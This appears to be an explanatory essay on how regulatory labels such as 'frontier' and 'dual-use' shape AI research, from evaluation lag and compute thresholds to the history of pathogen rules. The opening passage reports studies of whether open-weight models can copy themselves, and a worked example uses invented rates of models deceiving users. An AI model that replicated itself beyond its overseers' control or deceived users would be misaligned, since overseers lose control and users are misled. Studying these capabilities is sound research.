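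The most important difference here is that users can download Llama and Qwen but can only reach o1 through OpenAI's servers. Pan and colleagues left out models like o1 because a copy would still depend on the company's server, so it would not be a separate system by their definition. However skilled o1 is, it could not make a separate copy without first obtaining its own weights. The results for Llama and Qwen are some evidence that o1 has the necessary skills, but they don't show that o1, as OpenAI deploys it, could replicate itself.

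The companies' own tests seemed to show the opposite, since their models had completed only a few of the steps involved in self-replication. But the companies used different tests, and Pan and colleagues complain that they published too little detail for others to repeat them. The difference in results may be due as much to how well each team drew out the models' abilities as to the abilities themselves.

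A model's failure is much weaker evidence about stronger models than its success is. A stronger model can probably write a program that a weaker one can write, but it may also succeed where the weaker one fails. Iacono cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Part of the difference may come from changes in how OpenAI ran the test. Even so, if a paper had tested GPT-4o and concluded that "language models fail most real programming problems", its conclusion would have been true of GPT-4o but no longer true of language models in general a year later.

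A lag in the literature therefore weakens claims that AI can't do something more than it weakens claims that AI can. Claims that AI has a fault can also go out of date, because developers try to correct faults, and one found in an old model may be gone from its successor. OpenAI reported, for instance, that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions that involved web search. But some faults, such as convincing deception, take skill, so their absence from a weak model is little reassurance about stronger ones.

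### Why researchers test older and open-weight models

Running thousands of questions through a leading model can be expensive, and research grants don't always pay for it. Gringras and Salahshoor consider cost and limited access plausible reasons for the gap, but they did not test either. They warn that without funding for access, independent academics may be left studying older models while well-funded laboratories with industry ties do most of the work on current ones.

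Some studies need open-weight models for scientific reasons. Pan and colleagues could not have produced an independent copy of a model that runs only on a company's servers, and they could observe the whole process because they ran the models themselves. Their follow-up compared models of different sizes from the same family, which helps separate the effect of size from other differences. Developers of proprietary models rarely disclose the sizes needed for this comparison.

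Open weights also make a study easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays the same. A company can change or withdraw the model behind a product name, or send some requests to a different one. Iacono notes that Anthropic could send requests for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 if they triggered its safeguards.

However, reproducibility is a poor reason for testing an old proprietary model unless the paper identifies the exact version. A trial of "ChatGPT" that gives no version or date can't be repeated, and its results are still out of date. Only seven of the 40 papers in Iacono's audit identified the exact version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also accepted an access date or similar detail, and found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model met this looser standard.

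The time research takes may also explain why some papers don't test frontier models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes how findings can be partly outdated after months of study, write-up and peer review. In the medical literature, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints.

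Bin Tareaf and colleagues nevertheless argue that the main cause of the lag is which models researchers choose. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, randomised trials were no further behind than other studies. But 62.1% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 15.6% of preprints. Slowness could still be the cause, because only 22 trials tested a family still in development, and a model that is current when a slow trial begins may be discontinued by the time the trial is published. Researchers who began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and published in 2025 would appear to have chosen an obsolete model, although it was a reasonable choice when they started.

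An older model may also be the one people use. A hospital whose software runs on GPT-4o learns more from a trial of GPT-4o than from a trial of a better model it has not bought, as long as the paper presents the result as a finding about GPT-4o.

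## Can the label itself do harm?

Readers who see "frontier", "dual-use" or "systemic risk" in a title may form an opinion of the models before they read the results. Critics fear that such labels stigmatise open-weight models, make the leading companies look better and draw research towards distant dangers. Developers may also change what they build to gain or avoid a label. These claims rest mostly on argument. The closest measurements come from microbiology, where the US government has regulated a list of dangerous pathogens since 1997.

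### "Dual-use" models with open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for a report on dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, wrote the report and used the order's label in its title, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

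In export law, "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military uses. In biology, the US government uses "dual use research of concern" for work that others could directly misuse to threaten public health. People who know the term from either field may think of weapons when they hear it applied to a model. A university's lawyers might then hesitate to let a student work with an open-weight model in which nobody has found anything dangerous.

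A label can also make people suspicious of the wrong model. A hospital with a policy against "systemic risk" models would reject Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the EU's compute threshold, but could still choose DeepSeek-V3, which falls below it despite slightly better test scores.

NTIA did not treat the label as a reason for restrictions. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating limits on them. It also supported making the key components of powerful models widely available so that small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals could build on them. The law firm Akin Gump, in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), lists reproducible research among the benefits that NTIA weighed against misuse and security concerns.

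NTIA reached its conclusion by looking at marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what people can already do by other means, such as searching the internet or using a proprietary model:

marginal risk = risk with the open-weight model − risk without it.

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack in a given year is 2% before a model's release and 2.1% after it. The release has added 0.1 percentage points, which is the amount a ban could have prevented. The executive order's criterion of whether a model made weapons "substantially" easier to obtain hinted at such a comparison, but the label doesn't show how large the difference is.

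Marginal risk can miss a gradual increase in danger, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points to a 2% chance of an attack, the chance rises to 3%, even though each increase looked negligible. Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that, even with perfect forecasts of performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA added that it had relatively little insight into future models. It therefore asked the government to gather evidence, for instance on how long open models take to match the abilities of leading proprietary ones, according to the summary in Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It kept open the possibility of restricting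 access later.

Advocates of open technology responded mainly to the recommendation on restrictions. The Open Technology Institute, in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), welcomed the attention to both benefits and risks. Public Knowledge stressed the finding of too little evidence to justify restrictions. It also said that people commonly call these systems "open foundation models", a name that doesn't suggest danger. That may reflect unease about "dual-use", or just a preference for a shorter name.

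The case for stigma therefore rests on what the words suggest. NTIA's recommendation is evidence against the claim that the label pushes officials into restrictions, though only one decision by one agency. It has no bearing on less visible effects, such as a funder turning down a grant application. A researcher could measure those by sending reviewers two versions of the same proposal, one using the term "dual-use foundation model" and the other "open-weight language model", and comparing their scores.

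### The image of the frontier

"Frontier" has the opposite problem: it can sound like praise. The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum used it for a class of outstanding models that they were building themselves. But the word can also mean "possibly dangerous", which is how Anderljung and colleagues use it. Philosophers call a word with several related meanings polysemous. *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (Making Science Public, 2026) discusses a paper on "strategic polysemy" by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, which connects such ambiguity with hype and power. The idea applies to "frontier" because a company can use the flattering sense with customers and the cautious one with legislators.

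Some critics want to abandon the word "frontier". Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024) calls for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders criticise the frontier metaphor in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024).

Schneier and Sanders think the image of the frontier can again serve as a "permission structure", a story that makes rule-breaking seem acceptable. They draw on a debate among historians of the United States. In 1893 Frederick Jackson Turner attributed the country's development to its westward expansion, which he thought had made settlers self-reliant and given them a chance to rise. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick replied that one group had used the frontier to justify subjugating another.

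They see several parallels between the American frontier and the AI industry. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim the minerals they found, and AI companies have trained models on copyrighted material without a settled legal right to do so. They compare settlers, who treated the West as empty and ignored the people harmed by its growth, to OpenAI, which paid workers in Kenya little more than a dollar an hour to review disturbing material for the models behind ChatGPT. Americans used the belief that their country was exceptional to excuse it from common rules, and a race with China could become a similar excuse for its AI companies.

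These examples show that some AI companies have behaved like prospectors, but not that the word "frontier" made them do it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Kenyan workers did their work before "frontier model" became a common term in policy. Schneier and Sanders also propose remedies that have little to do with vocabulary, including fair employment for data workers, publicly run AI models and a cap on corporate profits. A government that adopted all of these could keep using the word "frontier" without much harm.

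American AI in early 2024 was described as "a largely unregulated frontier". Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating "frontier models" by that name. The frontier image evidently did not prevent legislation, though nobody knows whether legislators would have passed stricter laws if the models had been called something like "high-hazard models".

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* gives the usual practical defence of "frontier", that much work on AI governance is about the most advanced models of the moment. That is a good reason to have some term for them, but a weaker reason to keep "frontier", since "state-of-the-art models" picks out much the same group without evoking the settlement of the American West. The Institute for Law & AI maintains that metaphors can strongly affect both policy agendas and how a technology develops. If so,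 the choice between two equally precise terms matters. But critics of "frontier" offer historical analogy and argument, and no measurement of how the word affects readers.

### Distant dangers and present harms

A category can also draw attention away from what it excludes. Police facial recognition software has contributed to wrongful arrests, but because it is not a general-purpose model, it would not be a "frontier model" under the American laws, however much compute was used to train it. Researchers who select only frontier models will therefore not study it.

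Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* argues that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography deserve the attention that imagined catastrophes now get. According to Making Science Public, Jack Stilgoe similarly thought that industry had set the agenda for the British government's 2023 summit on frontier AI and that the risks discussed were mostly imaginary. A more moderate position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, undermine effective governance.

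Defenders of a separate category accept part of this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, and those of automated decision systems "concrete, common". It still thought frontier risks worth a hearing because the consequences could be catastrophic. The hearing covered both technologies, so in this case the frontier category didn't keep the committee from examining automated decision systems.

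A 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that harms 100 million people gives an expected 10,000 victims, as many as a harm that is certain to affect 10,000. But nobody can estimate such a chance precisely. If the true figure is 100 times lower, the expected number is 100, and if it is 100 times higher, it is a million. Someone who trusts the estimate has a reason to study the catastrophe first, but someone who thinks it could be wrong by a factor of 100 cannot clearly rank the two harms. Much of the disagreement about which harms deserve attention is about how far to trust such estimates, and a different label would not settle it.

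Another approach is to cover different risks in separate publications. A UK government paper on the future of frontier AI calls it very important to mitigate present risks such as disinformation, but leaves them to other publications. This is reasonable as long as those publications exist and the same officials read them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* also warns that AI governance should not focus only on the most advanced models.

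In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar finds moral attacks on other people's research agendas sometimes overwrought. He takes more seriously the objection that research on future risks tends to predict a technology's effects from its internal properties alone, although people will put it to unforeseen uses and fit it into many different institutions. This objection applies especially to a category defined only by training compute, which is an internal property.

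The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor offers only partial evidence on whether research has moved towards the frontier and its speculative harms. Most of the evaluations they scored left out the best available model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most research focuses on the best models. The complaint about a few firms has more support, because papers often tested GPT-4o. But OpenAI's popularity is enough to explain that, and many researchers presumably chose GPT-4o because they already had access to it. The audit also didn't record which harms researchers studied or who funded them.

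The word "frontier" doesn't necessarily direct attention to catastrophe. Making Science Public found a 2019 article on "frontier AI" in medicine that discussed ethical challenges in healthcare and called for guidelines to make such systems trustworthy. If attention has since shifted to catastrophe, the 2023 policy definitions and the funding behind them are more likely causes than the word alone.

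### Developers who avoid or seek a label

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, could apply to training compute. The evidence linking compute to ability comes mostly from models whose developers had no legal reason to save compute. Once legal duties depend on a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, a developer that would have used 1.2 × 10^25 has a reason to look for a way to get the same ability from 0.9 × 10^25. If several succeed, the models just below the threshold become more capable, and the threshold separates strong models from weak ones less well than it did in the data used to justify it.

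Distillation and the exclusions in the EU guidelines give developers the means to do this.

Some developers may want the label instead. A company must have a frontier model to join the Frontier Model Forum, and the word probably helps to attract investors and staff. The state laws reserve the most extensive duties for companies with large revenues, so a start-up could train a model above 10^26 operations and advertise it as "frontier" while taking on relatively few legal duties. Even a "High" rating for dangerous capabilities can advertise a model's power, including when the company assigned the rating as a precaution. If large companies tend to avoid a label and small ones tend to seek it, differences between labelled and unlabelled models will partly reflect company size.

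Economists have a way to look for avoidance. When a tax rises sharply at a certain income, they check whether suspiciously many people report earning just less than that amount. The equivalent here would be a cluster of models just below a compute threshold and a gap just above it. This would be difficult to detect from outside. Suppose that 40 models would naturally lie close to the threshold, 20 on each side, and that the developers of ten cut their training compute to stay below it. The true split is now 30 to 10, which would rarely arise by chance. But if outside estimates place a third of the models on the wrong side, an observer will count about

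30 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓ ≈ 23

models below the threshold and 17 above it, a difference that chance produces easily.

Estimates based on benchmark scores are even worse for this purpose because they tend to put unusually efficient models above the threshold. The European Commission is in a better position because it can ask providers for their training records.

Even a real cluster might have causes other than the law. Developers may use less compute for technical reasons, as OpenAI very likely did with GPT-5, or because they are short of chips or money. To attribute a cluster to the law, a researcher would want to see that it appeared after the threshold became known, moved when the threshold moved, and was absent among developers the law doesn't cover. Without such data, the claim that developers are avoiding the threshold rests on a plausible argument about incentives.

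### What happened to research on listed pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man trained in microbiology and with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law prohibited this. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring a list of dangerous "select agents", and from 1997 anyone who sent or received a listed pathogen had to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed or used a select agent and added background checks and criminal penalties.

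IAPS's *Catching bugs* has already examined the select agent programme as a possible model for AI regulation, partly because both fields progress quickly and some risks in both can arise during research itself.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, studied publications on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations, and divided the number of papers by research funding. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the averages needed to calculate how much the cost per paper rose.

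| Organism | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues summarise this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on the control organism also became more expensive. If the same general trend affected all three organisms, it accounts for a 1.5-fold increase, which leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

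The rules did not cause all of the remainder. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse co-chaired the committee behind the original rules and so has some stake in their reputation, but these are ordinary reasons to be cautious about the study's findings.

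Timing can also distort the ratio of papers to funding. Funding for this research rose steeply after 2001, and papers appear some years after the money. Suppose a field gets $10 million a year and produces 170 papers, or 17 per million. If its funding jumps to $50 million and the extra papers take two years to appear, the ratio drops to 3.4 per million until then, even though the field is no less efficient. The effect fades once the papers catch up, so it probably explains only part of a fall averaged over several years.

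Scientists' testimony does suggest that the rules slowed research and took money from it. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers thought their work took twice as long because of paperwork, and that money had gone into guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, recalled getting clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. About a decade later, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. The Army adds its own rules, so her experience may be worse than most. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations.

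Several feared effects did not appear. The number of papers rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had taken over. Although more than one prominent scientist had publicly announced that they would stop working with select agents, the study found an influx of new authors. Many of them did not stay, and turnover was higher than in *Klebsiella* research. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that these agents should be regulated, though many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

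One result comes closest to isolating the label's effect. Collaboration between American and foreign authors grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The rules on possession would have had little direct effect on that anthrax research, so the decline may reflect wariness of anything connected with anthrax. It could also reflect changes in funding or politics after the anthrax letters, and a general fear of select agents would not easily explain why collaboration on Ebola grew.

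Adding an agent to the select agent list is also easier than removing one. Officials must review the list every two years and may drop agents, but they have published no criteria for dropping them. For years they applied the same controls to every agent despite large differences in danger. In 2010 President Obama ordered a stricter tier for the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel chose 13. By 2024, officials had changed that tier only twice, each time by adding an agent.

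The comparison with AI is closest on this point and weakest on the burden on researchers. Select agent rules apply to the scientist, who needs a background check and a registered laboratory. The AI laws apply to developers, so a student who downloads an open-weight model "with systemic risk" doesn't need permission to study it. The study therefore offers no estimate of how much the labels "dual-use" or "systemic risk" burden AI researchers. Evidence remains limited even for pathogens. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) examined both the select agent rules and the policy on dual-use research, and found little if any quantitative data on their indirect effects more than 20 years after the first select agent list.

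## How should a study use a regulatory category?

A study of whether companies obey California's SB 53 has to use the law's own definition of a frontier model. A better measure of capability would pick out the wrong models, because the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations whether or not they are capable. In a study of deception or hacking skill, the same definition is only a proxy for something the researcher could often measure directly.

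### Counting models, checking compliance and measuring a law's effect

A researcher counting the models a law covers has to follow that law's accounting rules, even where other rules seem more sensible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) aims to close loopholes by having developers count nearly everything they spend on a model, including teacher models and discarded training branches. It notes that DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a figure that left out the training of the model V3 learned from. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 guidelines recommended a much narrower count that excluded discarded branches.

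A count of models under the EU AI Act should follow the European Commission's guidelines, which exclude teacher models, regardless of who is right about whether to include them. Casper and colleagues' broader count would suit a study of what it takes to build such a model.

Compliance studies also need the legal group. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and new laws increasingly base reporting duties on such documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had committed to do. This works even if the companies' models share no technical property.

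Which models a study should cover depends on the duty it examines. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires, based on how clear they are and whether the people affected can act on them. That duty applies to general-purpose models generally, so a sample limited to models "with systemic risk" would leave out many of the providers who must publish a summary.

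Estimating what a law has changed is harder, because developers might have changed their behaviour anyway. One common method compares the change among covered developers with the change among the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covered developers published safety reports for 50% of their models before a law and 80% after it, while other developers went from 30% to 45%. The estimated effect is

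(80 − 50) − (45 − 30) = 15 percentage points.

Estimating a law's effect by comparing the developers it covers with those it doesn't assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. It also assumes that the law didn't affect the uncovered developers. They may copy what the covered ones do, which would make the estimate too low.

A researcher comparing developers covered by a law with those that aren't should group them by what they were doing before they knew about the law's threshold. If a secretive company shrinks its next training run to escape the law, grouping by the new run would move the company into the comparison group. The covered group would then look more open only because that company had left.

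Comparing states won't help much either. California's law took effect a year before New York's and Illinois's, but people in New York can read the safety reports developers publish for California just as easily as Californians can.

### What a cut-off costs

When a study is about a property of the models, sorting them into "frontier" and "other" loses information. Under the American threshold, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP goes into the same group as one trained with 5 × 10^27.

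Sorting models into two groups by training compute discards information. Suppose the logarithm of compute follows a bell curve and the property being studied rises linearly with it, apart from random scatter. Splitting the models into two equal groups multiplies the correlation by about 0.80. The evidence from a sample is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, and 0.80² is 0.64, so 100 models sorted this way provide about as much evidence as 64 models with their compute figures kept. A threshold that picks out only the top 10% multiplies the correlation by 0.58, so 100 models sorted that way provide about as much evidence as 34 with their compute figures kept.

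A different problem arises when a study includes only models above the threshold. If *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the spread of log compute in the sample divided by the spread among all models, the correlation in the sample will be

*ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the correlation with compute is 0.7 across all models, it would be about 0.51 in a sample drawn from the upper half by compute and about 0.37 in one drawn from the top 10%. A researcher who saw 0.37 might conclude that compute hardly matters, even though compute varied too little in the sample to support that conclusion.

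The slope of the line (how much the property changes for each tenfold increase in compute) stays the same on average in such a sample, though the estimate gets less precise, so it is better to report than the correlation. But if a study picks models by their results, for example by including only those that scored well, the slope will be wrong too.

### Eight invented models

Suppose a researcher tests eight models on 1 October 2026 and records how often each one deceives the user about what it has done. Each model also has a general score, which is a single measure of broad ability, like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models and numbers are invented.

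| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | General score | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 2 × 10^25 | 50 | 43% |
| B | May 2024 | 2 × 10^24 | 44 | 29% |
| C | September 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 55 | 38% |
| D | August 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | 62 | 34% |
| E | December 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 68 | 24% |
| F | January 2026 | 4 × 10^24 | 63 | 12% |
| G | June 2026 | 8 × 10^24 | 66 | 10% |
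| H | July 2026 | 4 × 10^26 | 80 | 26% |

A researcher studying whether frontier models deceive more than others could define "frontier" by the European compute threshold, the American one, or a 12-month rule, under which a model has to beat every model that was available a year before the test. Here that means scoring above model D's 62.

| Definition of "frontier" | Frontier models | Their average | Average of the others | Gap (points) |
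|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | A, C, D, E, H | 33% | 17% | +16 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | D, H | 30% | 26% | +4 |
| 12-month rule | E, F, G, H | 18% | 36% | −18 |

A paper could use the same eight test results to report that frontier models deceive almost twice as often as other models, slightly more often, or half as often.

Because the data are invented, the reason is known. Each rate starts at 30%, rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, and falls by one point for every month after January 2024, as it might if developers were gradually training deception out of their models. The three definitions mix these two influences in different proportions:

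| Definition | Part of the gap from compute | Part from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | +13 | +3 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | +14 | −10 |
| 12-month rule | +1 | −19 |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP have far more compute than the rest, but they are also newer on average, and this age difference hides most of the effect of compute. Under the 12-month rule, the groups have nearly the same average compute on a logarithmic scale, so almost all of the gap comes from age.

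A regression on both log compute and release date would recover the rule exactly from these eight models. Real results are noisy, and eight real models would be too few to establish much, but the analysis would at least address the right question.

Leaving out the models below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the EU presumption, would mislead the researcher in another way. Across all eight models, the correlation between log compute and deception is 0.35. Among the five above the threshold, it is −0.60, because the largest of those five are mostly the newest. A researcher who studied only those five and ignored their dates would conclude that more compute goes with less deception.

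The gap also depends on which 12-month rule the researcher uses. Brundage and colleagues' rule allows a model to be up to a year behind the best. Model D was the best model until December 2025, so under this rule it still qualifies in October 2026, and the gap becomes −15 points.

### Saying what was compared

Readers can check a result that depends on a regulatory category only if the paper gives the category's definition, source and date. One sentence is usually enough: "A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the definition in California's SB 53 as in force in October 2026." A paper that doesn't need the legal definition can give its own. Iacono, for example, says he uses "frontier" for a recently released general-purpose system of high capability, whether or not anyone has shown it to be the best at every task.

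The paper should also list the models, so that readers who prefer another definition can reclassify them. Iacono proposes a standard set of "Model Facts", which includes the exact version, the provider, how and when the researchers accessed the model, its instructions and reasoning effort, the tools it could use, the number of repetitions, and any other model that judged its answers. In a study of deception, some of these settings could matter more than whether the model is above a threshold.

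Compute figures need an interval because outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more. Suppose the figure for model G in the example is an estimate that could be too low by a factor of two. If G's true compute is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it moves into the frontier group under the European threshold, and the gap falls from 16 points to about 9. The error also affects a study that treats compute as a continuous quantity, but there it only shifts G a short way along the scale.

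Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised accounts of their compute, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. Researchers can do the same on a smaller scale by stating whether a compute figure includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of a teacher model.

If a continuous measure of the property being studied exists, such as a score on hacking tests, the study should use it as the main variable and include compute as an additional variable at most. Compute or release date can still be the main variable when the study is about one of them.

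### Trying other cut-offs

Repeating an analysis with another threshold usually takes minutes, since the researcher already has the test results. Gringras and Salahshoor did this for their estimate that 8.9% of papers in four fields combine several problems. One of these problems is testing a model at least 12 points behind the frontier.

| Minimum distance from the frontier (ECI points) | Papers with all the problems |
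|---|---|
| 10.45 | 9.6% |
| 12 (main analysis) | 8.9% |
| 16.72 | 5.4% |
| 23.37 | 2.0% |
| 30.55 | 1.0% |

Moderate changes in the cut-off leave the estimate between about 5% and 10%. The direction of this trend means little, because the rate has to fall as the condition gets stricter.

Other choices made much more difference. Accepting either a general claim or the lack of a human comparison, instead of requiring both, raised the rate to 36.8%. Requiring a paper to omit all three settings checked (reasoning mode, tools and the software around the model), instead of any one, left only one of the 9,434 papers. A study should therefore vary the other parts of its definition as well as the number.

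Researchers who try many definitions can be tempted to publish the most striking result. The researcher with eight models could pick +16 or −18 after seeing both. One safeguard is to register the main definition before running the tests and to report all the results under the other definitions too. PREP-Eval, a protocol for AI evaluations, uses pre-registration partly so that readers can see whether the analysis led anyone to revise the study's goals.

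### Matching the claim to the test

Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%," which will stay true, with "Large language models achieve 68%," which may be false by the time anyone reads it.

Iacono doesn't think every claim needs the same care. For rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do, he recommends adding a note on the state of the frontier when a journal accepts the paper, and perhaps a small test of a newer model. For patterns of error, he suggests retesting representative failures. He offers this as a guide and has not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

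For safety audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which each finding comes with the conditions under which it holds and lapses automatically when an important one no longer does. A research paper can't easily lapse, but it can state its conditions. For the invented study, an honest conclusion without the word "frontier" might be: "Among eight models tested in October 2026, newer models deceived users less often and models with more training compute did so more often."

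### The VERSIO-AI checklist

VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor proposed after their audit of published evaluations, covers many of these practices. Version 1.2 has 13 items.

| Item | What authors report | Why it matters for a claim about frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact model version, as the provider names it | Lets readers sort the model under any definition |
| 2 | Provider and means of access | A chat product and direct access can give different results |
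| 3 | Dates of access or testing | Fixes which frontier to compare with |
| 4 | The model's tier in its family, and why the authors chose it | Shows whether a stronger sibling existed |
| 5 | Whether the claim is about the frontier, models in deployment or one tier | Has to fit the model tested |
| 6 | What the model is compared with, including the version | Gives a score some meaning |
| 7 | Reasoning mode on or off | Can change what one model is able to do |
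| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | Separates light from heavy use of that mode |
| 9 | Tools and retrieval | Separates the model's skill from what it can look up |
| 10 | Surrounding software and number of turns | Separates a model from a system built on it |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | Shows how hard the testers tried |
| 12 | Sampling settings and number of runs | Shows how stable the result is |
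| 13 | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with suitable caveats | Limits claims about "AI" in general |

Items 1, 5 and 7 form a "Core 3", which Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to require before sending a paper to reviewers. Item 5 does the most to prevent misuse of the word "frontier". A paper that tested gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller model in its family, would fail the item if it presented its results as findings about the frontier, but could pass if it presented them as findings about deployed models.

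None of the checklist's 13 items concerns training compute or a legal definition. A paper could therefore follow the whole checklist without making clear whether its "frontier models" are those covered by SB 53, the AI Act or neither. Studies that use a regulatory category need to add at least the definition, its date and a compute estimate with an interval. They would also need to report results under other cut-offs, which the checklist doesn't ask for.

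VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. In September 2026 Gringras and Salahshoor invited comments for 60 days, and they expect to change items 5 and 12 in particular. They have also published two incompatible versions of the minimum requirement. Under the version in the full specification and the template for journals, papers that fail item 1 or 3 would be rejected. Under the other version, papers that fail item 1, 5 or 7 would be rejected. No journal or funder is publicly known to have adopted either version.

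No one has tested whether the checklist improves papers, either. Gringras and Salahshoor list six papers they consider good examples, and they measured how often others already report similar details. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their main model; among papers from 2026, the share was 3%. These figures show that reporting needs to improve, but not that a checklist would improve it. A second audit is due in 2028, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that linking any improvement to the checklist would take a separate study.

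### Too much paperwork?

Researchers already face many checklists. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that many journals require one. Those it recommends include TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Yet *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), which tested language models on clinical questions, found no single guideline for its kind of study and had to adapt principles from several.

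Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer that other guidelines incorporate the VERSIO-AI items, and that VERSIO-AI be used on its own only where no other guideline applies. They estimate that the Core 3 would take about two sentences in most papers. That is a small burden, but it excludes the other ten items and the extra analysis that a regulatory category calls for.

Authors may also report the easy details and leave out more informative ones. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version but only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. A shorter list that editors check may do more good than a long, unchecked one.

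Testing newer models takes far more resources than describing old ones. Iacono considers a full rerun after every release disruptive and often unnecessary. A strict requirement to test current models would also be hardest on randomised trials, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that such trials in medicine tend to test older models. A slow, careful trial can still be useful if it accurately describes the model it tested.

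### Models that outsiders can't inspect

Authors can't report what only the company knows, such as the training compute of many leading models, and excluding those models would replace one bias with another. They should instead state what is missing. Under REFINE, another reporting checklist, authors who can't share some of their materials say so and give the reason. For compute, they can write "not disclosed; outside estimates range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP", run the analysis once with the model above the threshold and once with it below, and report both results. If the conclusion changes, the available data can't support it.

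### What lawmakers need to know

Legislators deciding whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold want to know how models above it differ from models below it, and a regression slope may be of little use to them. Sexton (2026) tells policymakers in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that training compute is a workable proxy for the frontier, although he wants definitions that focus on capability and change with the field. If research never mentioned the legal thresholds, it would be harder to judge whether they work.

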